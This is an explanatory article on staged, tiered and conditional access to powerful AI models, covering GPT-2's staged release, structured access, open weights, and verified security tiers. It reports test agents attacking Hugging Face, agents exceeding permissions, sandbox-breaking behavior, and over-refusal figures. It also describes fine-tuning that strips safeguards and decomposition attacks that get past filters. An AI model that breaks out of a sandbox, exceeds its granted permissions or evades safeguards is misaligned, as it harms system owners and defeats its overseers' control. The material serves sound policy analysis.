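# Staged and Conditional Access to Powerful AI Models

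## What access to an AI model consists of

An organisation that builds a capable AI model can keep it private or publish it for anyone to copy. Staged and conditional access covers the many arrangements in between. A provider may give some users the model before others, open certain functions only to people it has checked, or keep the power to cut users off. A few proposals for deferred ownership would let a user start with limited use and later gain a lasting copy. All of these arrangements respond to a tension described in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), written at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Closed models concentrate power in the few companies able to build them, but open models are harder to protect against misuse.

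The provider is the organisation that built or serves the model and sets the terms of access. The user is the person or organisation that receives access to the model, either through a service or as a copy.

### Weights, hosting, fine-tuning and safeguards

A modern AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for publishing weights in tiers, explains that training sets these numbers and that they hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run, study and alter the model without the provider's help or knowledge. A model has open weights if its provider has posted the file for anyone to download. The training data and code may stay secret, so "open weights" does not mean "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that nobody can recall the file once it has been posted.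 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed models.

Under hosted access, the weights stay on computers the provider controls. The user types into a chat page, or writes software that sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and gets back the output. The provider can log the requests, limit their number, and close the account.

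Fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to improve its performance in a language it handles badly. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can do it. Some providers also offer it through an API. The user uploads the examples, and the provider runs the training and keeps the altered weights on its own machines.

Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or alert someone to them. Some are refusals that the provider trained into the model's weights. Others, such as request filters and account monitoring, run on the provider's computers, so a downloaded copy lacks them. The copy keeps the trained refusals, but fine-tuning can remove them. This can also happen with hosted models if the provider allows fine-tuning, and Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, note that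 fine-tuning can override safeguards even when the user means no harm. In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged the technical remedies for open-weight models still immature.

### Six rights under one word

Access to an AI model consists of one or more of at least six rights: to query the model, fine-tune it, use it with fewer safeguards, hold a copy, pass that copy on to others, and decide when to change or retire the model.

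Querying is the most basic form of access. OpenAI's original API for its model GPT-3 allowed nothing else, as Solaiman records, and a provider can add fine-tuning to such an interface or leave it out. The right to use a model with fewer safeguards came to matter in practice in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. According to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, Hugging Face turned to leading closed models for help with its defence, but their safeguards got in the way, so it used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. Hugging Face could query the closed models like any other customer but lacked permission to use them for that work. GLM served as a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives an excluded party a comparable capability.

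A licence can let a user hold a copy of a model but forbid passing it on, which is hard to enforce because the file can be copied like any other. Some models on Hugging Face are gated, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that users often only have to agree to share a username and an email address to get access. Other model owners ask for more information or agreement to specific terms. Solaiman calls gating an unreliable technical mechanism for downloads, though still a barrier. Weights can also leak before the provider intends to share them. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

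Access can include the right to decide when a model changes or is retired, though this right gets little notice until someone needs it. A provider may change a hosted model without warning, even when a product or research project depends on it. A local copy stays the same for as long as its holder keeps it, which Solaiman and colleagues count among the benefits of running a model on one's own hardware. However, the provider cannot repair or retire that copy.

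### Four dials

In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) divide access into groups of people, aspects of the model (such as its weights or outputs) and styles of use (such as sampling, inspecting, fine-tuning and modifying). They define governing access as deciding which groups get which styles of access to which aspects, and under what circumstances. To compare schemes, it helps to combine aspects and styles into functions and treat time separately. Any scheme then specifies four things: who gets access, when, to which functions, and on what conditions.

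| Case | Who | When | Which functions | On what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Almost anyone with an account | From general release until the provider retires the model | Querying | Terms of use; full safeguards; the provider can close the account |
| Vetted security tier | Security professionals whom the provider has checked | While the approval lasts | Querying, with fewer refusals on security work | Proof of identity and purpose; monitoring; the provider can withdraw approval |
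| Timed preview | Selected partners | A set period before general release | Querying, sometimes more | Agreed purposes; often a duty to report findings |
| Licensed copy on the user's own machines | A customer that signs a contract | For the term of the licence, or for good | Querying, fine-tuning, holding a copy | Contractual limits on purpose and on passing the copy on |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | From publication, for good | Everything the weights permit, including removal of safeguards | At most a public licence |

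These settings are typical, but actual schemes vary. An access tier is a class of users who get the same functions and safeguards on the same conditions. A trusted-access programme gives vetted users functions or models that the provider refuses to others. A defender-first window is a timed preview for selected defenders before general release.

Much of the policy literature proposes ways to decide together who gets access, for what purposes, and to which functions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) bases these decisions on the model's capability. It allows anonymous use of deliberately limited models, requires registration and identity checks for stronger ones, and restricts frontier models to vetted organisations and purposes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) considers only outside evaluators and varies the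 functions they can use. For a minor update, an evaluator might get black-box access, which shows little beyond inputs and outputs. A large jump in capability calls for deeper access, and the highest of the paper's three levels gives white-box access, to the inside of the model, along with comprehensive information.

However, these aspects of access cannot be set independently, because conditions on use are much harder to enforce once users have a copy of the model. A provider can enforce the terms of a hosted service by closing an account. It must rely on a contract and the courts against a licensee who holds the weights, and it has very little recourse against an anonymous downloader.

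### GPT-2 and the first staged release

The term "staged release" comes from GPT-2, a language model that would look weak today. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 predicted the next word of a text, and could write whole paragraphs by doing so repeatedly. On familiar subjects, about half its attempts were reasonable. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold this version, along with the dataset and training code, because it feared people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonations, spam and phishing at scale. It published a much smaller version instead. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion.

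OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes in 2019: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November. (OpenAI's early posts give the first three as 117, 345 and 762 million, a counting error it later corrected.) The Next Web covered the final release under the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI began using the term "staged release" in May, defining it as "the gradual release of a family of models over time", with time after each stage to assess the effects. It also gave selected researchers the larger versions before the public, which it called partnership-based sharing.

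Between release stages, OpenAI assessed how easily people of differing skill could get coherent text from each model size and how much human effort that took. It also considered how soon others were likely to replicate and publish the model, what uses and misuses had appeared, and how strong the demand was for beneficial uses. It reasoned that withholding the 355-million-parameter version would achieve little because many actors could already train something similar.

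In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples beforehand. Detection software reached accuracies in the low to mid 90s in percentage terms, but OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% or more.

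The November findings were also mixed. The three larger versions of GPT-2 scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 on Cornell's ten-point credibility scale, and OpenAI took the small gain between the last two as a reason to publish the largest. A partner at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, less than OpenAI had said in August a deployed system would need. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

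The absence of misuse does not show that the delay worked. The public had only the smaller versions until November, so the delay may have prevented misuse, but the model may equally have been too weak to be worth misusing. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such systems grew more reliable and coherent. The final release in November did not follow strictly from the evidence. Others had released larger language models since August, and OpenAI said it kept to its plan partly to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. MIT Technology Review reported that researchers disagreed over whether the original decision was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt, and the events of the nine months could not settle the question.

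### How the term loosened

GPT-2's stages were separate models of different sizes, and OpenAI could not take back the weights of each one once it was published. With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights and served the model through an API. A provider that hosts one model has no series of sizes to publish in order, and "staged release" came to mean almost any release that starts with limited access, such as admitting a few testers before the public, allowing querying before fine-tuning, or setting low usage limits before high ones. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) already used the term for early access by chosen outsiders, which OpenAI would have called partnership-based sharing in 2019, and suggested that a neutral board choose the outsiders.

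Uses of the term "staged release" also differ on what triggers the next step. Solaiman describes release over a predetermined amount of time. OpenAI's 2019 plan was conditional, at least on paper. A partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could have stopped the release of the final size. A timetable is a much weaker check, because the next step happens unless somebody intervenes. The term is best used broadly, for release in steps by model size, user group or function, with a decision before each step.

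A delay alone does not count as a stage by that test. RedMonk finds that the weights of Chinese models are typically released 10 to 14 days after the announcement, while those of American models often take a hundred days or more, if they are released at all. Safety reviews used to explain most of these delays, but RedMonk now attributes them mainly to commercial reasons.

Hosting a model improved on the method used for GPT-2 because it lets the provider reverse a stage of the release. If early users find a flaw, the provider can patch the model or withdraw a function. Toby Shevlane's proposal for structured access builds on this ability.

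### From release to usable access

Solaiman described a gradient of six levels of access, based on generative systems that became public between 2018 and 2022. The first is the fully closed system, which nobody outside the developer can use, such as DeepMind's language model Gopher. Then come gradual or staged release (GPT-2), hosted access through a simple interface (the image generator Midjourney), API access (GPT-3) and downloadable weights (Meta's OPT-175B). A fully open system also publishes its training data, code and documentation, as the BigScience research community did with its model BLOOM. Greater openness lets outsiders audit and study more but leaves the developer with less control. Developers can also gate access to hosted, API and downloadable models.

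The gradient replaced a crude division between open and closed, but it mixes two kinds of category. Staged release is a process over time, while the other five levels are states. Solaiman acknowledges that GPT-2 began as a staged release and ended up downloadable. Kembery and colleagues add that a spectrum can suggest that uses grow in step with openness, though they don't have to. Publishing the training data, for example, would greatly help an auditor looking for bias but would hardly help someone writing phishing emails.

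In 2025, Solaiman and colleagues argued that release differs from access. Release makes a component available, but whether anyone can use it depends on resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (skills and interfaces) and utility (whether the model does what the user needs, for example in their language).

Resourcing is the easiest of these to quantify. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An NVIDIA H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 11 chips, or 12 to handle the longest texts it can take. At roughly $25,000 a chip, the price in early 2025, 12 chips cost $300,000, excluding servers. Rounding the weights to 8 bits reduces this to 8 chips and $200,000. Open models have since grown. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which alone would fill 35 H100s at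 8 bits each.

Most users of open-weight models don't pay for the hardware to run them, because other companies host the models and sell access by the token, a fragment of a word. In early 2025 a million tokens of input cost about $5 on Llama 3.1 405B and $10 on OpenAI's closed GPT-4. To a small firm the two offers look similar, since each comes with a price, an interface and a company that can refuse service. The difference matters when a company does refuse, because a customer of an open-weight model can try another host or, with enough money and skill, buy the hardware to run it.

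Easier access also helps people who want to misuse a model. Solaiman and colleagues point out that people used the early chat interfaces of ChatGPT and Google's Bard to produce malicious code. High costs are a poor way to prevent misuse, because they shut out academics, whom the paper names among the disadvantaged, sooner than they would a well-funded attacker.

### Control, maintenance and risk

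Every access scheme must divide control, safety maintenance and risk between the provider and the user. Control is the power to decide who uses the model, for what, and when the use stops. Safety maintenance is the continuing work that keeps safeguards effective after release: monitoring, patching, re-testing and eventually retirement. Risk is exposure to harm and to its cost, including harm to people who never agreed to any terms.

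With a public chatbot, the provider has nearly all the control and does the maintenance, while the user bears the risk that the service changes or disappears. With open weights, whoever downloads the file controls that copy and is responsible for maintaining it. With a licensed copy, control, maintenance and risk can fall to different parties. A hospital that runs one on its own machines decides which staff may use it, but may depend on the provider for patches that the provider cannot install. Its contract may also not cover who compensates a patient injured by a wrong answer.

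## The case for access that the provider controls and can withdraw

*Structured Access*, a 2022 book chapter by Toby Shevlane, makes the fullest argument for keeping a capable model on the provider's own computers. Structured access means that people use the model through a controlled interface, which lets the provider set conditions, monitor use and withdraw access. Shevlane wanted it to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends the harm, and to stop users from escaping the restrictions by modifying the model or building their own version. His main example was GPT-3, for which OpenAI approved the applications that outside developers built on the API. He did not count GPT-2's staged release as structured access, because the smaller models released first were worse at nearly everything, including harmless tasks, and users could modify them freely.

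### A tool on loan

A model's weights are both a file that people can share and a tool that writes essays or sorts social media posts. Earlier debate about "publication norms" in AI research focused on which parts of the file developers should publish or withhold. Shevlane thinks this approach fails for technology with both good and bad uses, because some users know too little to run the model at all, and anyone who can run it can use it for anything.

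Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, but left out the code needed to produce text from it. Some users therefore couldn't use the model at all, while others found replacement code online and had full use of it.

Lending the tool avoids the problem because the provider can allow some uses and block others, much as a keycard opens only some rooms of a building. Shevlane also compares structured access to laboratories that make DNA to order. These laboratories screen orders for sequences that could be used in a biological weapon, and they send customers the DNA but not the machine that made it.

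Some of the provider's controls govern how people use the model. A developer that doesn't want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, but that would make the model worse for everyone else. It could instead vet users and turn away those who plan to use the model for diagnosis. Shevlane calls this second kind of measure procedural, and hosting the model makes it much easier to enforce. OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into generally safe ones, such as extracting keywords, forbidden ones, such as spam, and a middle group that it judged case by case. It was wary of open-ended chatbots but would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions.

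Shevlane adds controls on modification and reproduction, since fine-tuning could otherwise strip out the restrictions built into the model.

### What ends when a copy changes hands

Hosting a model gives the provider five powers over its use, and the provider loses some or all of each power when users run a copy on their own hardware.

| Power | Hosted model | Copy on the user's hardware |
|---|---|---|
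| Monitor | The provider can see requests and look for abuse | The provider has no direct view of use |
| Limit | Quotas and rules that can differ by user and change at any time | Contract terms, or limits in the software that a skilled user may remove |
| Patch | One change on the server reaches every user | A fix reaches only the users who install it |
| Revoke | The provider closes the account | An expiring licence key may work, but less securely |
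| Retire | The provider switches the model off | Old copies keep running |

The main argument for access that the provider controls is that the provider can withdraw it. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects become clear only when they are already irreversible. A developer that hosts its model can correct a mistake after release, whereas publishing the weights requires it to predict misuse correctly beforehand. Being able to correct mistakes matters more when a model's effects are harder to predict.

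A provider that controls access can also retire a model. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older security model, from its API on 1 February 2027 and has told customers to move to a newer one before then. If customers had their own copies, they could keep using the model after that date.

Shevlane does look for ways to keep control of a local copy. A developer can make a model so sensitive to changes in its weights that fine-tuning ruins it, or encrypt the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key. He still calls local control an uphill struggle. Some products, such as self-driving cars, need a local copy anyway because they cannot rely on an internet connection.

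Closing an account on a hosted model stops further use, but the user keeps any answers already obtained, such as a working attack on a bank's software. Hosting also does not fully prevent copying, because a rival can train a new model on the outputs of the old one, a process called distillation. Shevlane suggested quotas on queries as a defence, though a quota per account does little against someone who controls many accounts. CNA, the Singapore broadcaster, reported on 5 November 2026 that OpenAI was seeing more attempts at misuse, including by groups trying to distil its models.

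Hosting also costs money that many academic laboratories don't have. Shevlane proposed solving this with a shared platform that would host models for many developers and employ experts to decide who should get which capabilities. He also wanted outside researchers to be able to study a hosted model in depth, for instance by sending the provider an analysis program and getting the results back.

### Tying answers to verified users

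Structured access leaves open how a provider should handle a request that is dangerous from one person and routine from another. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might somebody who wants a virus to escape the immune system. A filter that reads only the question must treat both people alike. Context from the conversation does not help much, because anyone can claim to work at a hospital.

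A provider that refuses both the researcher and the attacker is over-refusing, and the researcher gets no answer. If it answers both, it is under-refusing and allows what Evžen Wybitul, at ETH Zurich, calls decomposition attacks, in which an attacker splits a plainly harmful question into several ordinary-looking ones and combines the answers.

He proposes refusing such requests by default and answering them for users who have proved something about themselves outside the chat. The scheme runs as follows:

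1. The provider and experts in the field sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk. Work with a dangerous pathogen, for example, breaks down into how to procure it, grow it, purify it and use the specialised equipment. The experts rate each part by how often it serves harmless and harmful ends.
2. The provider attaches a check to each category. In the biology example, basic knowledge needs none, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR need proof of identity, and questions about viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate.
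3. When the model produces an answer, a classifier looks for restricted categories in it, and the system compares any it finds with the user's credentials.
4. A user without the right credentials gets a refusal that names the missing check. If the classifier is unsure, the system can instead log the exchange more closely and review the answer before it goes out.

Controlled access depends on the classifier, and Wybitul considers three designs. Separate models for separate groups of users would be the most robust, since the ordinary model would lack the restricted knowledge, but a provider might have to maintain dozens of them. Filters that run alongside the model already exist, but they are often less capable than the model they monitor, which attackers can exploit. Wybitul himself proposes the third design, which would train each restricted subject into a small module of the model so that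 the provider could detect when the model used that knowledge. An attacker who suppressed the module would also lose the knowledge. Nobody has tested the design for this purpose.

Wybitul argues that the scheme can reduce over-refusals but cannot add to them. If the provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, legitimate users lose nothing and can now get an answer by verifying. This is right about convenience, but the scheme makes the model less safe unless the checks keep out nearly all attackers, because an attacker with a good forgery can now get an answer that the provider previously refused to everyone.

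Under-refusals are harder to fix, since the provider must verify users before giving them knowledge that was freely available. Wybitul estimates the burden using a deliberately crude version of the scheme that requires verification for every question about pathogens. It would affect 0.85% of all queries. For comparison, he cites an existing filter, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which wrongly refused about 0.5% of queries. The estimate suggests that the burden would be small across all users, but it would fall almost entirely on biologists, who may face it every day. The paper presents the scheme as a high-level proposal and reports no trial of it.

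### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had the most developed access tiers. Both applied them mainly to cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers use the same skill to find flaws. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model it announced on 30 September 2026, according to 9to5Google.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply |
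|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Defensive work, such as malware analysis, sorting reported flaws and checking fixes | Individuals aged 18 or over, and organisations |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, including writing exploits | Organisations only |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, finding and confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers |
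| Anthropic: Red Team Access | The above, plus authorised simulated attacks | Organisations only |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Testing of high-risk systems, such as power grids and flight software | A small number of organisations |

OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. An earlier OpenAI policy plan based its graduated tiers on trust, "mission need" and defensive impact. People outside the programme can still use the ordinary models to review code and write patches, but with standard safeguards.

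A member's benefits depend on the model as well as the tier. According to OpenAI's help page, Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but standard safeguards still apply to them on GPT-6 Astra, the flagship launched in September, and on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Red members get fewer refusals on all of these models, along with models trained specially for security work. OpenAI says it is working to extend the Astra terms to Blue members.

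Because it uses special models, Red is a partial version of the separate-models design that Wybitul thought impractical. OpenAI can manage this design because it has only one sensitive field and a handful of models to handle. Its developer page for the Red model, OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, also lists fine-tuning as unsupported. Shevlane had imagined that providers would vet the changes users wanted to make, but OpenAI doesn't allow any.

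GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November 2026, has the tightest terms. OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, a step above the "High" rating of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. CNA reported that only selected Red customers would have it at first, and that all approved Red customers would follow in the coming weeks. GPT-5.6 Cyber became available to every Red customer the same day. An organisation approved for Red must obtain separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

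To use GPT-6 Cyber through the API, those organisations must also send requests from internet addresses on an approved list, so a stolen password or API key does not work from other addresses. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, a report for the news site CyberScoop, adds that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when somebody asks for high-risk actions. OpenAI also watches for rule-breaking by the model itself, a precaution that follows the attack on Hugging Face in July. Part of the model's training simulated that attack to teach it which systems to leave alone.

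The provider can control access even when its model runs on another company's machines. Eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service can use GPT-6 Cyber there through Daybreak Red, but OpenAI still approves each customer. OpenAI names JPMorgan Chase as a bank that tests its defences with OpenAI's security models this way.

### One model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. It began doing this in June 2026, offering Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The November versions are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

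If a Fable user asks for help with most kinds of biology research, or with security work that Anthropic's filters class as high-risk, the filters block the request and a weaker model answers instead. The substitute is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The user still gets some help, but not at the level that worries Anthropic.

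Organisations can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Ordinary users get the same model with a filter, which saves Anthropic from training a special model for each group but means that only the filter keeps ordinary users from the full capability. This is tolerable because the model is hosted, so users cannot remove the filter.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on 6 October, set up the three security tiers and merged Project Glasswing, an earlier scheme for selected partners, into them. All three tiers include Mythos and differ in how much Anthropic's filters block. Even Red Team Access keeps real-time blocks on actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access.

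Anthropic tested what the tiers change, using Claude Opus 5.5 and a benchmark of ten multi-stage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results:

| Safeguards in force | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| No verified access | 50 of 50, at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50, at some point | 4 |
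| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The 16 failures under Red Team Access came from the model's limits, since no filter intervened. The difference between 34 completed operations and 4 comes from the safeguards, which suggests that the tiers separate defensive from offensive help. But the test is small, and Anthropic ran it on its own product. Its tasks also resemble attacks, so it does not measure how often the safeguards block a Defense member during ordinary defensive work.

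Anthropic also widens access to a restricted model by limiting customers to one task. Claude Enterprise customers outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed. Shevlane's mathematics chatbot relied on the same idea of limiting what the model can be used for.

### One applicant's path

A freelance researcher who looks for flaws in clients' software and wants fewer refusals from OpenAI's models can apply only for Blue, because Red has no individual route. She needs a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves she is the one signing in and holds a secret she cannot copy to another machine. A passkey stored on her phone does not qualify. She must also turn on OpenAI's strictest account settings, which disable passwords and codes sent by email or text message.

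Then she proves her identity and waits for a decision. Neither passing every check nor being a paying customer guarantees approval. OpenAI also weighs her intended use, the risk, and how much she can strengthen security for others. SecurityBrief UK also lists legal attestations among the programme's controls. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, so her location may rule her out before anyone looks at her work.

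If OpenAI approves her, she must switch Daybreak on in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, before making a request. Otherwise, the model applies its standard safeguards. She may analyse malware and check a patch on systems she owns or has explicit permission to test. She may not resell her access or build it into a product for clients.

One day she asks for a working exploit against a client's server, to prove that a flaw is real. The client has agreed, but the request goes beyond Blue. OpenAI's system may block it, slow it down or pass it to a fallback model, or the model may decline. If she thinks the system has misread a clearly defensive request, she can send Support the exact message and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. To get the exploit, she would need to work through an organisation with Red approval.

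An approved user can lose access without misusing anything. If they turn off the required account settings or remove their only qualifying key, OpenAI can withdraw its approval. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, they must then fix the fault, verify their identity again and reapply, with no promise of success. A user who loses every sign-in method can get back in with a recovery key after a 48-hour wait, but without one they may lose the account permanently.

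She has few ways to appeal. She can repeat a failed identity check if the system offers another attempt, but support cannot overturn the result or tell her which check she failed. If OpenAI suspends her over a policy matter, it tells her in the notice what she can do next. The help pages describe no review by anyone outside the company.

At Anthropic she would apply for Defense Access, where a record of reporting flaws counts in her favour and the company aims to reply within a few days. Anthropic, too, excludes individuals from Red Team Access. A security firm that applied might wait a few weeks but, if it qualified for Defense Access, would have that in the meantime.

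### False identities and vetted users who leak

An attacker can get past identity checks by stealing an approved account, applying under a false name, or applying under a real name and concealing the purpose. The hardware key mainly protects against stolen accounts, because a thief in another country would need the physical key. It doesn't stop an applicant who lies and then buys a key. Wybitul expects ordinary identity checks, which cost under $2 a user, to deter people and leave a trail for investigators. For higher risks, he wants certificates that are harder to obtain.

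An example with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty of screening applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 50 of them mean harm. If the checks stop 90% of those 50 and turn away 4% of the other 9,950, they admit five attackers and reject 398 honest people. Stricter checks would admit fewer attackers but would probably reject more honest people. Looser checks would do the opposite.

The best reply to this objection is that the provider can revoke access. Under hosted access, the five attackers can use the model only until the provider catches them through monitoring, whereas anyone who received the weights would keep them for good. The provider can therefore tolerate some mistakes when granting access, provided that it monitors use afterwards.

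OpenAI has had to withdraw access because of its own mistake. It found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts, apologised, and told their owners to apply again under the current requirements. In describing the episode, OpenAI does not explain what the fault was or whether it had let in anyone unqualified. The episode shows that a vetting system can fail without an attacker, and that the provider could undo the failure. However, the affected users lost access with no guarantee of getting it back.

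Vetted users can also pass on what they obtain. The terms prohibit resale and sharing, and company administrators can restrict Daybreak to certain employees or projects. Neither measure stops an approved employee from copying an exploit into a private message. Monitoring may reveal who requested the exploit, which helps an investigation but comes too late to prevent the leak. Still, an employee without access to the weights can leak only answers the model has already given, not the model itself.

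Even when a member is honest, an AI agent carrying out many steps on their behalf may go beyond what it is permitted to do. OpenAI has urged Daybreak users of Codex to switch to a mode that reviews actions requiring elevated permissions before they run and can block destructive ones.

### Legitimate work refused

The providers admit that their safeguards catch harmless requests. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had set them cautiously to release the model quickly. In early testing, Fable 5.2's safeguards produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1's, with a larger fall for cybersecurity than for biology. Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

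Security professionals' ordinary work looks suspicious, so an average across all users is a poor guide to their experience. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported on a set of requests that included privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a system than its owner granted). The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of these requests, and the version for Blue members responded to 2%.

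For this kind of request, Blue approval made almost no difference. OpenAI wrote in August that Blue "removes those guardrails" which block legitimate defensive work, but on its help page it now promises only fewer refusals, with most safeguards still in place, which fits the figures better. The result is partly deliberate, since OpenAI reserves offensive techniques for Red, but it leaves out independent researchers who need such techniques to prove that a flaw exists. Some researchers complain that these limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers.

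Safeguards that vary by person can also become stricter. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. This gives the provider a milder option than closing an account, but a user flagged by mistake may receive worse answers without any formal suspension to contest.

### Privacy

Verification links a real name to a record of requests, and in security work those requests can describe unfixed flaws. Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear policies and logging methods that protect privacy. Monitoring also makes revocation useful, so a provider that stopped monitoring would weaken the case for hosted access.

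In the week before GPT-6 Cyber's launch, OpenAI began telling Blue members with personal accounts that it would soon use data from their sessions "to improve our models", including to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. The notice applied even to members who had turned off data sharing. Members objected that OpenAI would train on their work and then compete with them.

The Vanguard USA reported only that customers could keep opting out of model training. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, confirmed this in an interview with Johnson, but said that even when people opt out, OpenAI could still use their data for safety purposes, such as preventing abuse of its models. Members therefore rely on OpenAI's word that their work stays out of general training, and that limit may be hard to police because improving a safeguard can itself involve training a model.

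Large customers can negotiate more. At OpenAI, Daybreak approval is separate from "zero data retention", under which the company does not keep a customer's requests. A customer with zero retention must set up a system called Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic's verification programme requires retention so that the company can look for misuse. Anthropic planned an alternative for later in the autumn that would let eligible companies store the data in cloud systems they control. Until then, it exempted organisations already approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without retention. The freelance researcher has no comparable option on OpenAI's individual route.

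Data retention also worries customers who aren't involved in security testing. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, from the analyst firm Forrester, noted that Anthropic kept all traffic on both models for 30 days, and warned clients that safety monitoring had moved closer to being potentially visible to government.

### The provider's own power

Every safeguard described so far protects against misuse by users. Shevlane recognised that structured access also concentrates power in the developer, which may have a commercial interest in its decisions and may not have to account for them.

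He replied that publishing a model does not distribute that power in the way people assume. Each person who downloads the weights can use them as they like, but has no say over how anyone else does. Open weights provide "democratisation" if the word means wide use, but if it means collective decisions about how people should use a technology, they make those decisions harder to enforce. Wide availability also doesn't always help the weak. Handcuffs, for example, are easy to buy, but they mostly strengthen the police, who have the legal right to use them.

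The reply is a stronger argument against publication than for leaving decisions with a company. Shevlane accepted this and proposed that governments set rules for access or that a trusted, neutral third party make the decisions. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic still wrote the terms of their own access tiers and judged most applications themselves. A researcher rejected by OpenAI's identity check could not find out why.

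## The case for giving defenders a head start

A provider that controls access to a new model can also choose who gets it first. This matters most in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same skill. Supporters of giving defenders early access argue that the order of access matters more than whether the provider releases the model at all. If everyone gets it on the same day, both sides start looking for flaws at the same time, and attackers usually have less work to do. With a head start of some months, defenders can repair flaws before attackers have the same means of finding them.

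The plan works only if defenders turn early access into patches that people install, and if attackers can't get an equally good substitute in the meantime.

### The 90-day deadline

The idea comes from coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting a software flaw privately to whoever can fix it before telling the public. Publishing a flaw immediately would reveal it to attackers before anyone had patched it, but never publishing it would remove much of the pressure to patch.

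The best-known compromise comes from Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software. The team gives a developer 90 days to release a patch (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the developer meets the deadline, the team publishes the details of the flaw 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise it publishes them at the deadline, although a developer who has nearly finished can get up to 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

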